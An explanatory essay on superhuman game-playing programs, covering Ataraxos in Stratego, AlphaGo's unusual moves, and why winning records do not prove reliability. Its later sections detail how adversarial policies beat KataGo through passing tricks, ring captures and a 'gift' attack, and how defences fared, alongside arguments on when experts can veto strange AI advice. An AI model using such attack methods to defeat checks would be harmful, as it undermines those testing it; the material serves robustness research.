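In July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*, Ataraxos played Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who had been ranked first for more than 600 weeks. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. *Nature* published the work in October 2026.

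The researchers spread the 20 games over three weeks so that Niemeijer could prepare between them, and they paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. They also told him that the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and use it again in the next game. AtaraxosAI's archive of the games, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, mentions that Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion and one of DeepNash's developers, considered this a large handicap for the program. If the players had been equally strong and the games independent, the probability of a result at least this one-sided in the program's favour would have been less than 0.00026. The games weren't independent, because Niemeijer changed his play from one to the next, but that should have helped him rather than the program.

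At the Stratego World Championship that August, Ataraxos played 40 demonstration games against attendees, winning 38 and losing 2. (Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives 39 wins, but the paper gives 38.) These games add a variety of opponents and styles, though the opponents can't all have been as strong as Niemeijer.

Training took 163 million games. The set-up and move networks trained for a week on 16 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, and the belief network trained for four days on 4 of them. The total cost was less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, partly because the researchers wrote a simulator designed to update about 10 million boards per second. Sokota and colleagues conclude that such methods are now practical for many strategic problems that can be simulated quickly and accurately. Stratego has exact rules that can be programmed into such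 a simulator. The researchers also mention negotiation and military conflict as examples of hidden information, but building the simulator may be the hardest part for these.

### How Ataraxos bluffs and takes risks

Players who faced Ataraxos told the researchers that it plays differently from top human players. It more often puts valuable pieces at or near the front and its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend. Its movements give away less about what its pieces are. It uses some bluffs less often than people do, but it also uses bluffs that people think are much too risky. It accepts an early draw more readily when playing on would be unfavourable, and when it is behind, it stalls and harasses the opponent in ways that some players find rude.

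Infobae quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the developers, as saying that people may be alarmed when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the program does not overreact or give away its secrets. This fits the logic of the betting game. If a player always rescues the Marshal when an unknown piece approaches it, the opponent can tell which piece is the Marshal. Leaving it in danger some of the time protects the secret, but the player will occasionally lose the piece, and an observer who sees only the loss would probably call it a blunder.

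Players also called some of the program's gambles arrogant and said it seemed "preternaturally lucky". Some of this may be how a well-judged gamble looks to a person who cannot see the odds. Ataraxos's style looked unusual to these players, but their impressions don't establish how often it bluffed in comparable positions, how often a champion would have, or which of its unusual habits made it stronger.

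Barrage Stratego, a faster variant with 8 pieces per side, involves more bluffing and more risk. Without search, a Barrage version of Ataraxos beat the players ranked first, third and fourth in the world in matches of 50 games each. The closest match was against Niemeijer, then ranked first, who lost by 26 games to 21 with 3 draws. With search, it beat him in a second match by 31 to 14 with 5 draws, although he had by then played 50 games against a program with the same set-ups and a similar style. Over all four matches, it won 122 games, lost 64 and drew 14. Even a player who is clearly better than the world's best can lose about a third of the games, so a single defeat or a single bluff is poor evidence of a mistake.

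The same techniques produced programs for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. These programs outperformed earlier ones, but the guarantee of a two-player zero-sum equilibrium does not apply, because neither game is a contest between two individual players.

### DeepNash

DeepMind's DeepNash, presented in 2022, also learned by self-play but did not search during play. In April 2022 it won 42 of the 50 games its developers counted on the website Gravon and reached the top three of the site's ranking. It trained on about 5.5 billion games, more than 30 times as many as Ataraxos. Sokota and colleagues estimate that this training would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices, based on one developer's recollection that it lasted two to three months.

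Sokota and colleagues also argue that the Gravon result overstated DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had moved to another site by then, and the rest didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses they could exploit repeatedly. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 and lost 9, and Niemeijer was among those who beat it. This is a rival team's account, but the championship record supports it. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between their program and DeepNash, and DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

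### Speed and restrictions in real-time games

In real-time games, a program can also win by acting faster or more precisely than people. OpenAI Five, a team of agents for the video game Dota 2, beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in 2019. The agents received the state of the game directly as data, and the match allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. The win showed superhuman play under those restrictions. Good strategy and teamwork surely contributed, but the result doesn't show how much they mattered compared with fast, well-coordinated execution.

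DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, allows a slightly better comparison because DeepMind changed the conditions. In matches published in January 2019, the first version beat two professionals 5–0 each. It could observe all the visible parts of the map at once, while people have to move a camera around, and critics pointed to its bursts of very fast and precise control in battles. A version that had to use a camera then lost a live game to one of the same professionals. Later that year, with a camera view and limits on how fast it could act, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated players, which is very strong but does not establish that it was better than the best players. The versions were also trained differently, so nobody can say exactly how much of the early advantage came from the interface.

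*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that OpenAI Five also played against a pool of its past versions and received many hand-designed rewards along the way, while AlphaStar trained in a league that included agents whose task was to exploit the others. Training against such opponents is another way to counter cycling, because a policy can't forget how to beat an old strategy that it keeps facing.

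Straka and colleagues trained an agent to play Generals.io without such a pool. In this game, players expand their territory on a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. They see only their own cells and the neighbouring ones, plus a scoreboard with each side's total land and army, so a player can feint on one side while sending an army unseen around the other. The agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors, playing only against its current self, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The two bases started close together at first, because an untrained agent almost never finds a distant one by accident. The distance grew in stages as the agent improved.

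Training also used regularisation, in the form of a bonus for keeping the policy random. The agent that entered matches used a running average of the network's weights. After the early part of training, this averaged version was on average about 65 rating points stronger than the latest version. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains responses to opponents that the latest version no longer meets. They also found that three schedules for weakening the bonus and the updates worked about equally well, whereas Sokota and colleagues had considered the schedule crucial. The disagreement remains open because Straka and colleagues trained only one agent with each schedule.

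On the game's public ladder, the agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games over two months and was first in all ten weekly rankings. It also beat the two strongest humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The first match is overwhelming evidence that the agent was the stronger player, particularly since it did not change over the 256 games and its opponent could have learned from each of them. The second is less certain, because a player only as strong as the opponent would win at least 32 of 50 games about 3% of the time.

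The agent had no advantage in how often it could move, because Generals.io limits every player to one move per half-second turn. It also ran on an ordinary laptop. But people have to decide within half a second, for hundreds of turns. The agent may be a better strategist, or it may only make fewer hurried mistakes. A match with longer turns would help to tell which.

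## Why strong moves can look like mistakes to experts

The professionals who watched AlphaGo play Lee Sedol in March 2016 had time to study each move, and they still thought one of its best was a mistake. Experts can misjudge a strong move because the program is optimizing for a slightly different goal, because the benefit comes later than people can read ahead, because the rule the move breaks holds only for human play, or because the move rests on too many small considerations to put into words. But a strange move can also be bad, as some of AlphaGo's were three days later in the same match.

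### Move 37

AlphaGo had won the first game and played Black in the second. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it towards the edge. White's stone was on the fourth line from the edge, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says that players learn from a very young age to make this move only on the third or fourth line. The player under pressure gets territory along the edge in return, and four lines of it usually seems too much to give away.

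Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, writes in a commentary quoted by Plaat that many players thought the stone was in the wrong place. According to Silver, they suspected that the operator placing stones for the program had made an error. Lucas Baker, who knew both Go and the technology behind AlphaGo, was explaining the games to colleagues in DeepMind's London office. Even so, the move took him aback and he stopped talking. Marc Lanctot, who was in the room, recalls that they spent the next hour or two guessing at AlphaGo's plan.

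After the match, Google said that by its data a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37. AlphaGo could estimate this because one of its networks had learned to predict moves from records of human games. The number measures how rare the move was, not how good it was. About 325 points on the board were still empty, and strong players would almost never choose most of them, usually for good reasons.

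Silver says that move 37 is now part of Go knowledge, and Google DeepMind (2026) calls it decisive because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The company sees "incredible foresight" in this, which is probably too strong. When Fan Hui examined AlphaGo's data, he found that it had not been considering the move a few turns earlier and discovered it only after White's move 36. This is less surprising given that move 37 pressed against the stone White had just played, but it means that the shoulder hit was not part of a plan AlphaGo had been preparing.

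AlphaGo's win is also weak evidence that move 37 was good, because that move was only one of the 106 stones it played in the game. The professional An Younggil called Lee's reply "exquisite" and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame, although Lee said he never felt ahead. A more direct test would be for a stronger program to compare the position after move 37 with the position after the best alternative.

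### Winning by a little

AlphaGo valued a position by its estimated chance of winning, regardless of the margin. Suppose one move wins 84% of games, by 2 points on average, and another wins 80%, by 20 points. Either move loses by 10 points when it loses. The average margin is then 0.08 points for the first move and 14 points for the second. An expert who counts territory would say the first move gives up about 14 points, but AlphaGo would play it because it wins four more games in every hundred.

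People have good reason to want the larger lead because it protects them against their own later mistakes. A program that rarely errs in the endgame needs less protection. The 84% is therefore an estimate of how often the program would win from that position, and a person playing on without the program might do better with the other move.

AlphaGo's quieter moves were hard to grade because a move that looked weak might have been protecting a lead. The commentator An described move 80 of the first game as "slack". In *Four More Games*, the Go programmer Kierulf wondered whether he could trust the commentary, and whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing the remaining risk. In game two, move 167 looked to commentators like a blatant mistake that gave Lee a fighting chance, but An suggested that such a move might be better understood as a "declaration of victory".

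Some slack moves really are inferior, though. When a program estimates its chance of winning at close to 100% for nearly every move, tiny errors in those estimates can determine which one it plays. *SAI* (2019), a paper on a program for Go on a small 9-by-9 board, describes a game against the professional Hayashi Kozo in which the developers had switched off the settings that make the program try for a bigger win. At move 18, Hayashi played what the paper calls a regular move for a strong human, and the program's estimated chance of winning jumped to 86%. It won easily, but its developers suspect that its choices after move 27 were suboptimal.

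*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) treats the same pattern as a possible sign of cheating. In one game, a player's moves became sloppier, as measured in points, after the estimated chance of winning had reached 98%. The paper concludes that the player was very likely consulting a program. Because that conclusion rests partly on the sloppiness, the game isn't independent evidence that programs play this way.

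Outside Go, experts and programs may also differ over risk. Meta's Diplodocus plays Gunboat Diplomacy, a version of the board game Diplomacy in which the players can't talk to each other. As Germany, traditionally an army power, it built fleets, which are of little use in defence, and relied on France not to attack its weak western front, and most French players didn't. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped to develop another of Meta's programs, told Dharna and colleagues that he and other experienced players could probably improve their average results by copying this opening. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do very well in.

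Zijlstra understands the strategy and accepts that it works on average. He objects to the risk, and the program's results can't show that he is wrong to object. An organisation with only one chance to get a decision right has even more reason to care about the worst case.

### Benefits too far ahead to read

Go players read ahead by imagining moves and replies. In another of Hayashi's games, SAI's analysis found a sequence of 30 moves that would have won him a race to capture stones. The move he played lost the race. If each side has three plausible choices at every turn, there are about 59,000 possible sequences of 10 moves and about 206 trillion of 30. Forced replies greatly reduce these numbers, but overlooking a single reply can still make the whole sequence fail. Once found, such a sequence is fairly easy to check, because a sceptic can play through it and try other replies.

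Move 37 is harder to check. AlphaGo could not have reliably read a hundred moves ahead. It relied on its value network and quick simulated games, which together indicated that Black tended to do well after this move. To confirm that, people would have to play many games from the position about as well as AlphaGo, some with the move and some without it.

*Domain-Level Explainability* (Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) lists delayed advantages among the difficulties of strategic problems. An advantage may become measurable only long after the action that produced it, and the results may look bad in the meantime. An expert who reviews such a strategy halfway through will therefore tend to object even if it is going well.

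### Rules that summarise human play

A rule of thumb summarises what happened when people tried something, so the rule depends on who tried it and how they followed it up. In 2017 the poker program Libratus beat top professionals with a style that included overbets, which are bets larger than the pot. Noam Brown, who led its development, says in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that people usually bet between $25 and $100 into a $100 pot, whereas Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000. Top players had ignored such bets because they associated them with bad players, who go all in for no reason.

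Professionals had thus mostly seen overbets used badly. Overbets work with the right mix of strong hands and bluffs, so avoiding them was sound advice for anyone who couldn't find that mix. A rule like this can also last a long time because few people test it. If strong players never make a shoulder hit on the fifth line, there are no records of how they do after one.

In a statement on Google Arts & Culture, Fan Hui says that AlphaGo's decisions are "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play". This describes AlphaGo Zero better than the version that played Lee, which had learned from human games and had to use search to override what it had learned.

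Experts can sometimes tell that a move of this kind is harmless, even if they would not have played it. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan comments on a game that AlphaGo played against itself and assures readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint. But he also asked two other professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, about an earlier exchange of moves, and they said that it was unusual but lost nothing.

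### Too many small reasons

A neural network can combine a very large number of small effects into one estimate. Suppose an expert weighs five considerations, and on each of them an odd move lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point compared with the usual move. Suppose the network also responds to 200 minor features of the position, and the odd move gains 0.05 points on each. The odd move loses 5 points and gains 10, so it is better by 5 points, even though the five largest considerations all count against it. Each minor feature matters little by itself, and few people could use a list of 200.

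Real networks combine features in more complicated ways than simple addition, which makes a short summary even harder. This cause has less direct evidence than the other three. Baker's difficulty with move 37 is consistent with it, but there may have been a short explanation that he hadn't yet found. If players have since absorbed the idea behind the move, as Silver says, humans must be able to understand at least part of the reason for it.

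### Move 78

AlphaGo led the match 3–0 when the fourth game began, and during that game commentators were starting to think Lee's position was lost. Then, with move 78, he wedged a white stone into the middle of Black's area in the centre. Gu Li called it a "divine move" and said he had not foreseen it at all. Google puts the chance of it being played at 1 in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37.

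AlphaGo's reply at move 79 was a mistake. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, tweeted that the program thought it was doing well and did not realise its error until move 87. WGBH's *after three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes his clarification that "thought" and "realisation" referred only to the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and plunged at move 87. Counting move 79, AlphaGo placed four stones before the drop.

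From move 87 to move 101, AlphaGo made a series of very bad moves, and it resigned after move 180. Its disregard for margins probably explains some of the bad moves. If a program counts only wins, a big loss is no worse than a small one, so when its estimated chance of winning is low, it may try moves that work only if the opponent misses an obvious reply.

AlphaGo's strange moves had turned out well all week, and commentators at first wondered whether these were also unusual strategies that would pay off, according to The Verge Today's *Alphago deepmind go match 4 result*. Hassabis's tweets confirmed that they were mistakes, but even DeepMind's own readout had been wrong for eight moves. In a statement published by beSUCCESS, AlphaGo's side said it was hard to know when and where holes in its knowledge would occur, or to find weaknesses "from internal evaluations alone".

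Experts can't use the program's confidence to tell a discovery from a blunder. AlphaGo plays the moves its search favours, so it rates a move highly even when the search has missed a flaw in it. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was high from about the middle of game two, when professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, and it did win. In game four, it still estimated a 70% chance of winning when it blundered, and it lost.

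Experts may also have overrated Lee's move. On the day of the game, apetresc (2016), in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, asked other players on a Go forum whether it would have worked if Black had replied one point to the side, at L10 instead of K10. Some contributors there thought L10 was the stronger reply, but one had heard that Gu Li and Ke Jie, another leading professional, had both found variations that favoured Lee. Nearly four years later, AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review on a site for analysing Go games, reported that KataGo would have kept a comfortable lead. If so, Black had a good answer to the "divine move", though the move was still an excellent choice for a player who was already losing.

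### When an objection tells you almost nothing

Suppose a program makes 12 moves that no expert would have proposed, of which 10 are discoveries and 2 are blunders. Experts object to 9 of the discoveries and to both blunders. Before the experts are asked, the chance that a given one of these moves is a blunder is 2 in 12, or 17%. If they object to it, the chance rises only to 2 in 11, or 18%, so their objection is very weak evidence that the move is a blunder.

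Even competent experts can misjudge these moves. They might approve nearly all of the program's ordinary moves and catch nearly every blunder by a human player. Their judgement fails only where the program departs from human practice, and those are the moves we would most want them to assess.

The weight an expert's objection deserves depends mainly on how often the program's strange moves are mistakes. If a weaker program made 2 discoveries and 10 blunders, and experts objected to all 12, they would be right 83% of the time. By the fourth game against Lee, commentators had good reason to think AlphaGo was stronger than that, so they were slower to recognise its real mistakes.

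It can still make sense to give experts a veto. Suppose each discovery gains 1 unit and each blunder loses c units. Accepting all 12 of the stronger program's moves gains 10 − 2c, while accepting only the one that nobody objects to gains 1. The veto is better if a blunder loses more than 4.5 times what a discovery gains. Where failure would do serious harm, people may therefore be right to reject strange advice even if they can't tell good from bad. But they would also give up nine discoveries out of ten, which are much of the reason for using the program.

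### Are superhuman strategies non-intuitive by definition?

Andrulis and colleagues classify results that are both unexpected and superior as "superhuman disruptions", which leaves out the rest of a superhuman program's play.

One of their own examples doesn't fit the claim well. After losing to OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 player BlitzDota said the system did things he had never seen anybody do. But he also said that when he sees it make a play, "it clicks in my head" and he wonders why people aren't doing the same. He could see the point of these plays immediately, even though he would not have proposed them.

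Several studies have measured how often programs and people choose the same move. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared chess programs with human players rated 1100 to 1900, who are well below professional level. Strong versions of Leela, an open-source program that learns much as AlphaZero does, chose the human's move up to 46% of the time. One version matched 40% of the moves whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

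Even models meant to predict human moves are often wrong. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), two such models were right 52% and 56% of the time. Leela, which is trained only to win, does not seem very far behind, though the two studies used different games, so the figures are only roughly comparable. The gap is even smaller in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network came within about five percentage points of a similar network trained to imitate people at predicting human moves. *PGD* (2022), a study of professional Go games, found that professionals' agreement with the moves programs prefer rose sharply after 2016, mainly in the first 50 moves, as they began to copy the programs.

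An expert who didn't choose a move may still have considered it, or may readily accept it afterwards. The agreement figures therefore put an upper limit on the share of moves that experts would not have thought of, but they don't show how many of those moves experts would misjudge.

Much of a program's advantage could come from moves that nobody would notice. *PGD* also found that higher-rated professionals lose less per move on average, as measured by a program. A program that loses a tenth of a point less per move than its opponent gains 10 points over 100 moves without playing anything remarkable. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* describes the suspected cheating case as possibly its most obvious to a strong human player, but picks out only 9 of Black's first 31 moves as ones that few people would consider.

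Superhuman play is partly unintuitive to experts, and how much varies with the game, the program and the date. Experts can review the moves they find familiar much as they would review a colleague's work. The strange moves may be few, but they can include the ones that decide the game.

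## Why a winning record does not show reliability

A program's winning record is an average over the opponents and positions that happened to come up, and an opponent who studies the program can steer the game towards other positions. This limits what results can show about a superhuman strategy, which experts often can't judge by its moves either. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays better than any professional in ordinary games. In 2022, researchers trained a program that beats KataGo more than 97% of the time, though the new program loses to amateurs.

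### What a clean record can establish

Suppose a policy fails with an unknown probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 trials without a failure would happen only about 5% of the time. After such a run, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. For any large n, the limit is roughly 3/n:

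$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record against professionals rules out only a loss rate above about 5%. A thousand trials without a failure would lower that limit to about 0.3%, which may still be too high for a policy that acts often, because it would mean an average of three failures per 1,000 decisions. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure, which is possible in a simulator but not in most real settings.

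A winning record is also weaker evidence if the games are not independent. When two programs play a thousand games that all begin the same way, the result may be closer to one trial repeated a thousand times.

The limit also holds only if later situations come from the same distribution as the test. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker that beat KataGo, then added a rule to KataGo that blocked the attack. The protected KataGo won all 1,000 games against the old attacker. This puts that attacker's chance of winning a game below about 0.3%, but the limit doesn't apply to other attackers. When they trained a new attacker against the protected KataGo with search turned off, the new attacker won all 1,048 games.

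### Exploitability

Average-case performance is the mean result over some distribution of opponents and situations, such as the players on a particular website. Worst-case performance is the result against the opponent who does the most damage. For two-player zero-sum games, exploitability measures how bad the worst case is. Let u(π,σ) be the average result for a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ, and let v* be the result that an equilibrium strategy guarantees. The exploitability of π is

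$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi,\sigma)$$

In the betting game described earlier, v* is half a unit per hand. A bettor who bets every hand has the best possible record against a caller who always folds, but averages 0 against one who always calls, so their exploitability is 1/2. A bettor who never bluffs has a worse record against the caller who always folds, but never averages less than a third of a unit against any caller, so their exploitability is 1/6.

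Calculating a policy's exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent against it. Savcı does this for matrix games and poker games, but Go has too many possible states (about 10¹⁷²) for anyone to do it. Instead, researchers usually freeze the policy and train a new opponent against it. They call this opponent an adversarial policy if it wins by finding the frozen policy's weaknesses rather than by playing well in general.

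Training an opponent to beat a program gives only a lower bound on the program's exploitability. If a win at Go counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the game's value v* is 1/2. If the opponent wins 97% of its games, the program scores 0.03, so its exploitability is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. If the opponent rarely wins, the program may be robust, or the opponent may have missed its weakness.

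### How the attack on KataGo worked

The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. During training, it could also submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but not the weights. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this access. KataGo did not change throughout.

Wang and colleagues trained the attacker much as KataGo had been trained, but with some changes. An AlphaZero-style search assumes that the opponent plays like the program doing the searching, so they had the attacker's search take KataGo's replies from KataGo's own network instead. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because its goal was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. It started from random weights and would have lost practically every game to a strong opponent, so they began with early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one whenever the attacker won often enough.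 Later they let KataGo search more.

The attacker first learned a trick with passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. People then agree which stones are dead and remove them, but under the rules used in these games, the board was scored automatically with those stones still on it. The attacker secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and KataGo got no points for the area because it still contained enemy stones. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way when KataGo played without search. Training the attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo.

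Some observers dismissed this as a technicality, arguing that KataGo had won by human standards. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had switched off its settings for human-style scoring. But the trick was easy to stop. It worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and it failed completely once the researchers added a rule forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result.

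The new attacker, trained against the protected version, found a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the whole ring by filling every empty point next to it. A person can see the danger coming, and novices can easily learn to avoid it, but KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

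The ring attack beat the protected KataGo in 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (search simulations) per move, a setting that makes it much stronger than the best humans. It beat the unprotected version in 97.3% of games. With ten million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many, the unprotected version still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be as low as about 58%, but even that is a poor result for a setting that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The study's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, shows positions in which KataGo failed to find the correct move even with a billion visits.

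The attacker's training took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, a graphics processor common in AI research. This was about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, which is a lot for a hobbyist but far less than it would take to build a better Go player by the usual method. Working at the same time, Timbers and colleagues used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers attacker won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

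### From the attacker to other programs and people

Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against the Go program Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but its search still assumed that its opponents would reply as KataGo would, and they often didn't. A person can adapt better. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running.

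He won even after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. By comparison, the leading professional Shin Jin-seo had a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo 2–1 in 2026. Other people have since used ring attacks against several more top programs.

Keeping a policy secret may not protect it. The researchers needed access to KataGo's network to find the weakness, but Pelrine needed only game records to exploit it, and he could exploit it in Leela Zero too. In principle, an attacker could practise on a public program and then use the same attack against a private one of the same kind.

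### Amateurs beat the program that beats KataGo

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No set of ratings can represent this cycle. The attacker's 97% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 600 points on the usual scale, so its rating would have to be about 600 points above KataGo's and also below the amateurs' ratings, which are far below KataGo's.

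Strategies can form a circle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. Beginners' strategies in other games may form circles too, but some theorists had expected these to become rare among very good players, where the better one should normally win. The ring attack shows that a circle can include one of the strongest players there is, if another player in it specialises.

The circle also shows that self-play can miss a weakness. Idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an equilibrium strategy, but in practice KataGo trained only against copies of itself, which shared its blind spot for rings and so did little to correct it. Wang and colleagues used much the same algorithm and kind of network but changed the opponent and the goal. They found the weakness with a fraction of KataGo's training, so it can't have survived merely because KataGo hadn't trained for long enough.

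Enthusiasts and professionals had also played KataGo and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either weakness. Pim Niemeijer prepared for three weeks to play Ataraxos, the Stratego program, which made his a more deliberate test, but he had only 20 games in which to look for a weakness.

The attack partly weakens the claim that KataGo is superhuman. Strong players can now beat KataGo because they have had time to study it. The claim still holds, but only for games in which both sides try to play good Go.

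### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, a new KataGo network won all 50 test games against the old attacker with only 32 visits per move. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training against the newer networks, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against that new network at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

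Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence further and tried two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. They argue that it should be unusually easy to build a robust Go program. The programs are far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves, and playing well need not conflict with resisting attacks, because a perfect player would do both. The ring attack is also simple enough to explain to a beginner.

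Tseng and colleagues started with two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had at least twice as much of the special training as the one from May 2023. For the next defence, they trained the defender until it could beat the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved defender, alternating for nine rounds. In each round, 18% of the defender's games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. Finally, they trained a new player with a different type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, and KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging groups that fails on large ones. The new player used a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

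They then trained new attackers against each defended player.

| Defended player | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the ninth round's attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
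| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of its own research. The "gift" attack is the only one in the table that doesn't depend on a ring. KataGo gives up two stones, apparently for nothing, in a position where it would then need to capture one back. Go forbids that capture because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, so a dead group of the attacker's stones comes back to life. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives a marker for every move this rule forbids.

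After nine rounds of alternating training, the defender beat all the earlier attackers in most games when it used a little search. The separately trained attacker still learned to beat it at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. Tseng and colleagues say that people barely notice the differences between ring attacks and find them all about equally easy to stop. They seem to be different problems for the network, which learned to stop the ring attacks it had trained against but not ring attacks in general.

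The vision transformer was weaker than KataGo for the same amount of search. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it reaches the level of top humans at 32,768 visits, which the website's *Vision transformer* page describes as just short of superhuman. It won two of three games against professionals. Low strength alone can't explain its defeats, since the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo and loses to amateurs, also beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The weakness therefore doesn't require a convolutional network. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, but they can't rule out that the cause is deep learning more generally, or that a much deeper transformer would do better.

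Defending against any fixed attacker took little computation, and the 4% in the table shows that a defender with enough search can sometimes hold off a new attacker. During the nine rounds, attacking took 18 times as much computation as defending. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a program might become robust by training against a large enough collection of attacks, if someone found a way to produce them with much less computation. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the defender keep learning while it is in use.

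### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

The May 2024 network appears to be the newest that anyone has attacked in a published study, so the robustness of KataGo's current networks is an open question. KataGo's website added a strong new network in March 2026, and the program now supports transformers. Greater strength in ordinary games is little reason to expect that the weakness has gone, because KataGo was already superhuman when the attackers found it. The change to transformers is also little reason, because the vision transformer had a 78% loss rate. Tseng and colleagues mention a player that combines convolutional and transformer networks. It handled a set of ring positions better than a purely convolutional player but was still vulnerable.

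KataGo's *Extra Networks* (2025), a page of additional networks for download, warns that one very small network may be especially weak with very large groups and races to capture, more so than "neural nets in Go already are in such cases". The warning dates from April 2025, more than two years after the special training began, and hints that the weakness remains. But it is a passing remark about networks in general, and weaker evidence than a new attack would be.

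### Blind spots without an attacker

Some positions are hard for a program even when no opponent has been trained to produce them. In *Diversifying AI* (2023), Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues at DeepMind tested AlphaZero on hard chess puzzles, including positions in the style of one by the mathematician Roger Penrose. In Penrose's position, Black has far more pieces, including three dark-squared bishops. Chess programs have tended to rate this as an easy win for Black, but a person can see that Black's pieces are stuck and that White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Three bishops on the same colour hardly ever appear in a normal game, so a network gets almost no practice with them in self-play.

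Zahavy and colleagues then trained a team of AlphaZero players. The players shared one network, with an extra input that specified which player it should act as, and training rewarded them for playing differently from one another. The team solved twice as many of the hard puzzles as AlphaZero. When the researchers chose a suitable player for each opening, the team also gained 50 rating points over AlphaZero in ordinary chess, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against it. Diversity therefore helped in strange positions without reducing average strength. However, the puzzles are a fixed test, and a team that solves more of them could still lose to an opponent trained to find weaknesses its members share.

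Another approach is to search directly for situations in which a program plays badly. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, did this with TiZero, a leading program for a football video game. His method divides the pitch into 160 areas and stores difficult situations by where the ball is. It makes small changes to a situation, measures how much worse TiZero does from there than another policy would, and keeps the change if the gap has grown. This maps TiZero's weaknesses, including mistakes with offside, whereas a trained attacker tends to settle on one trick that works.

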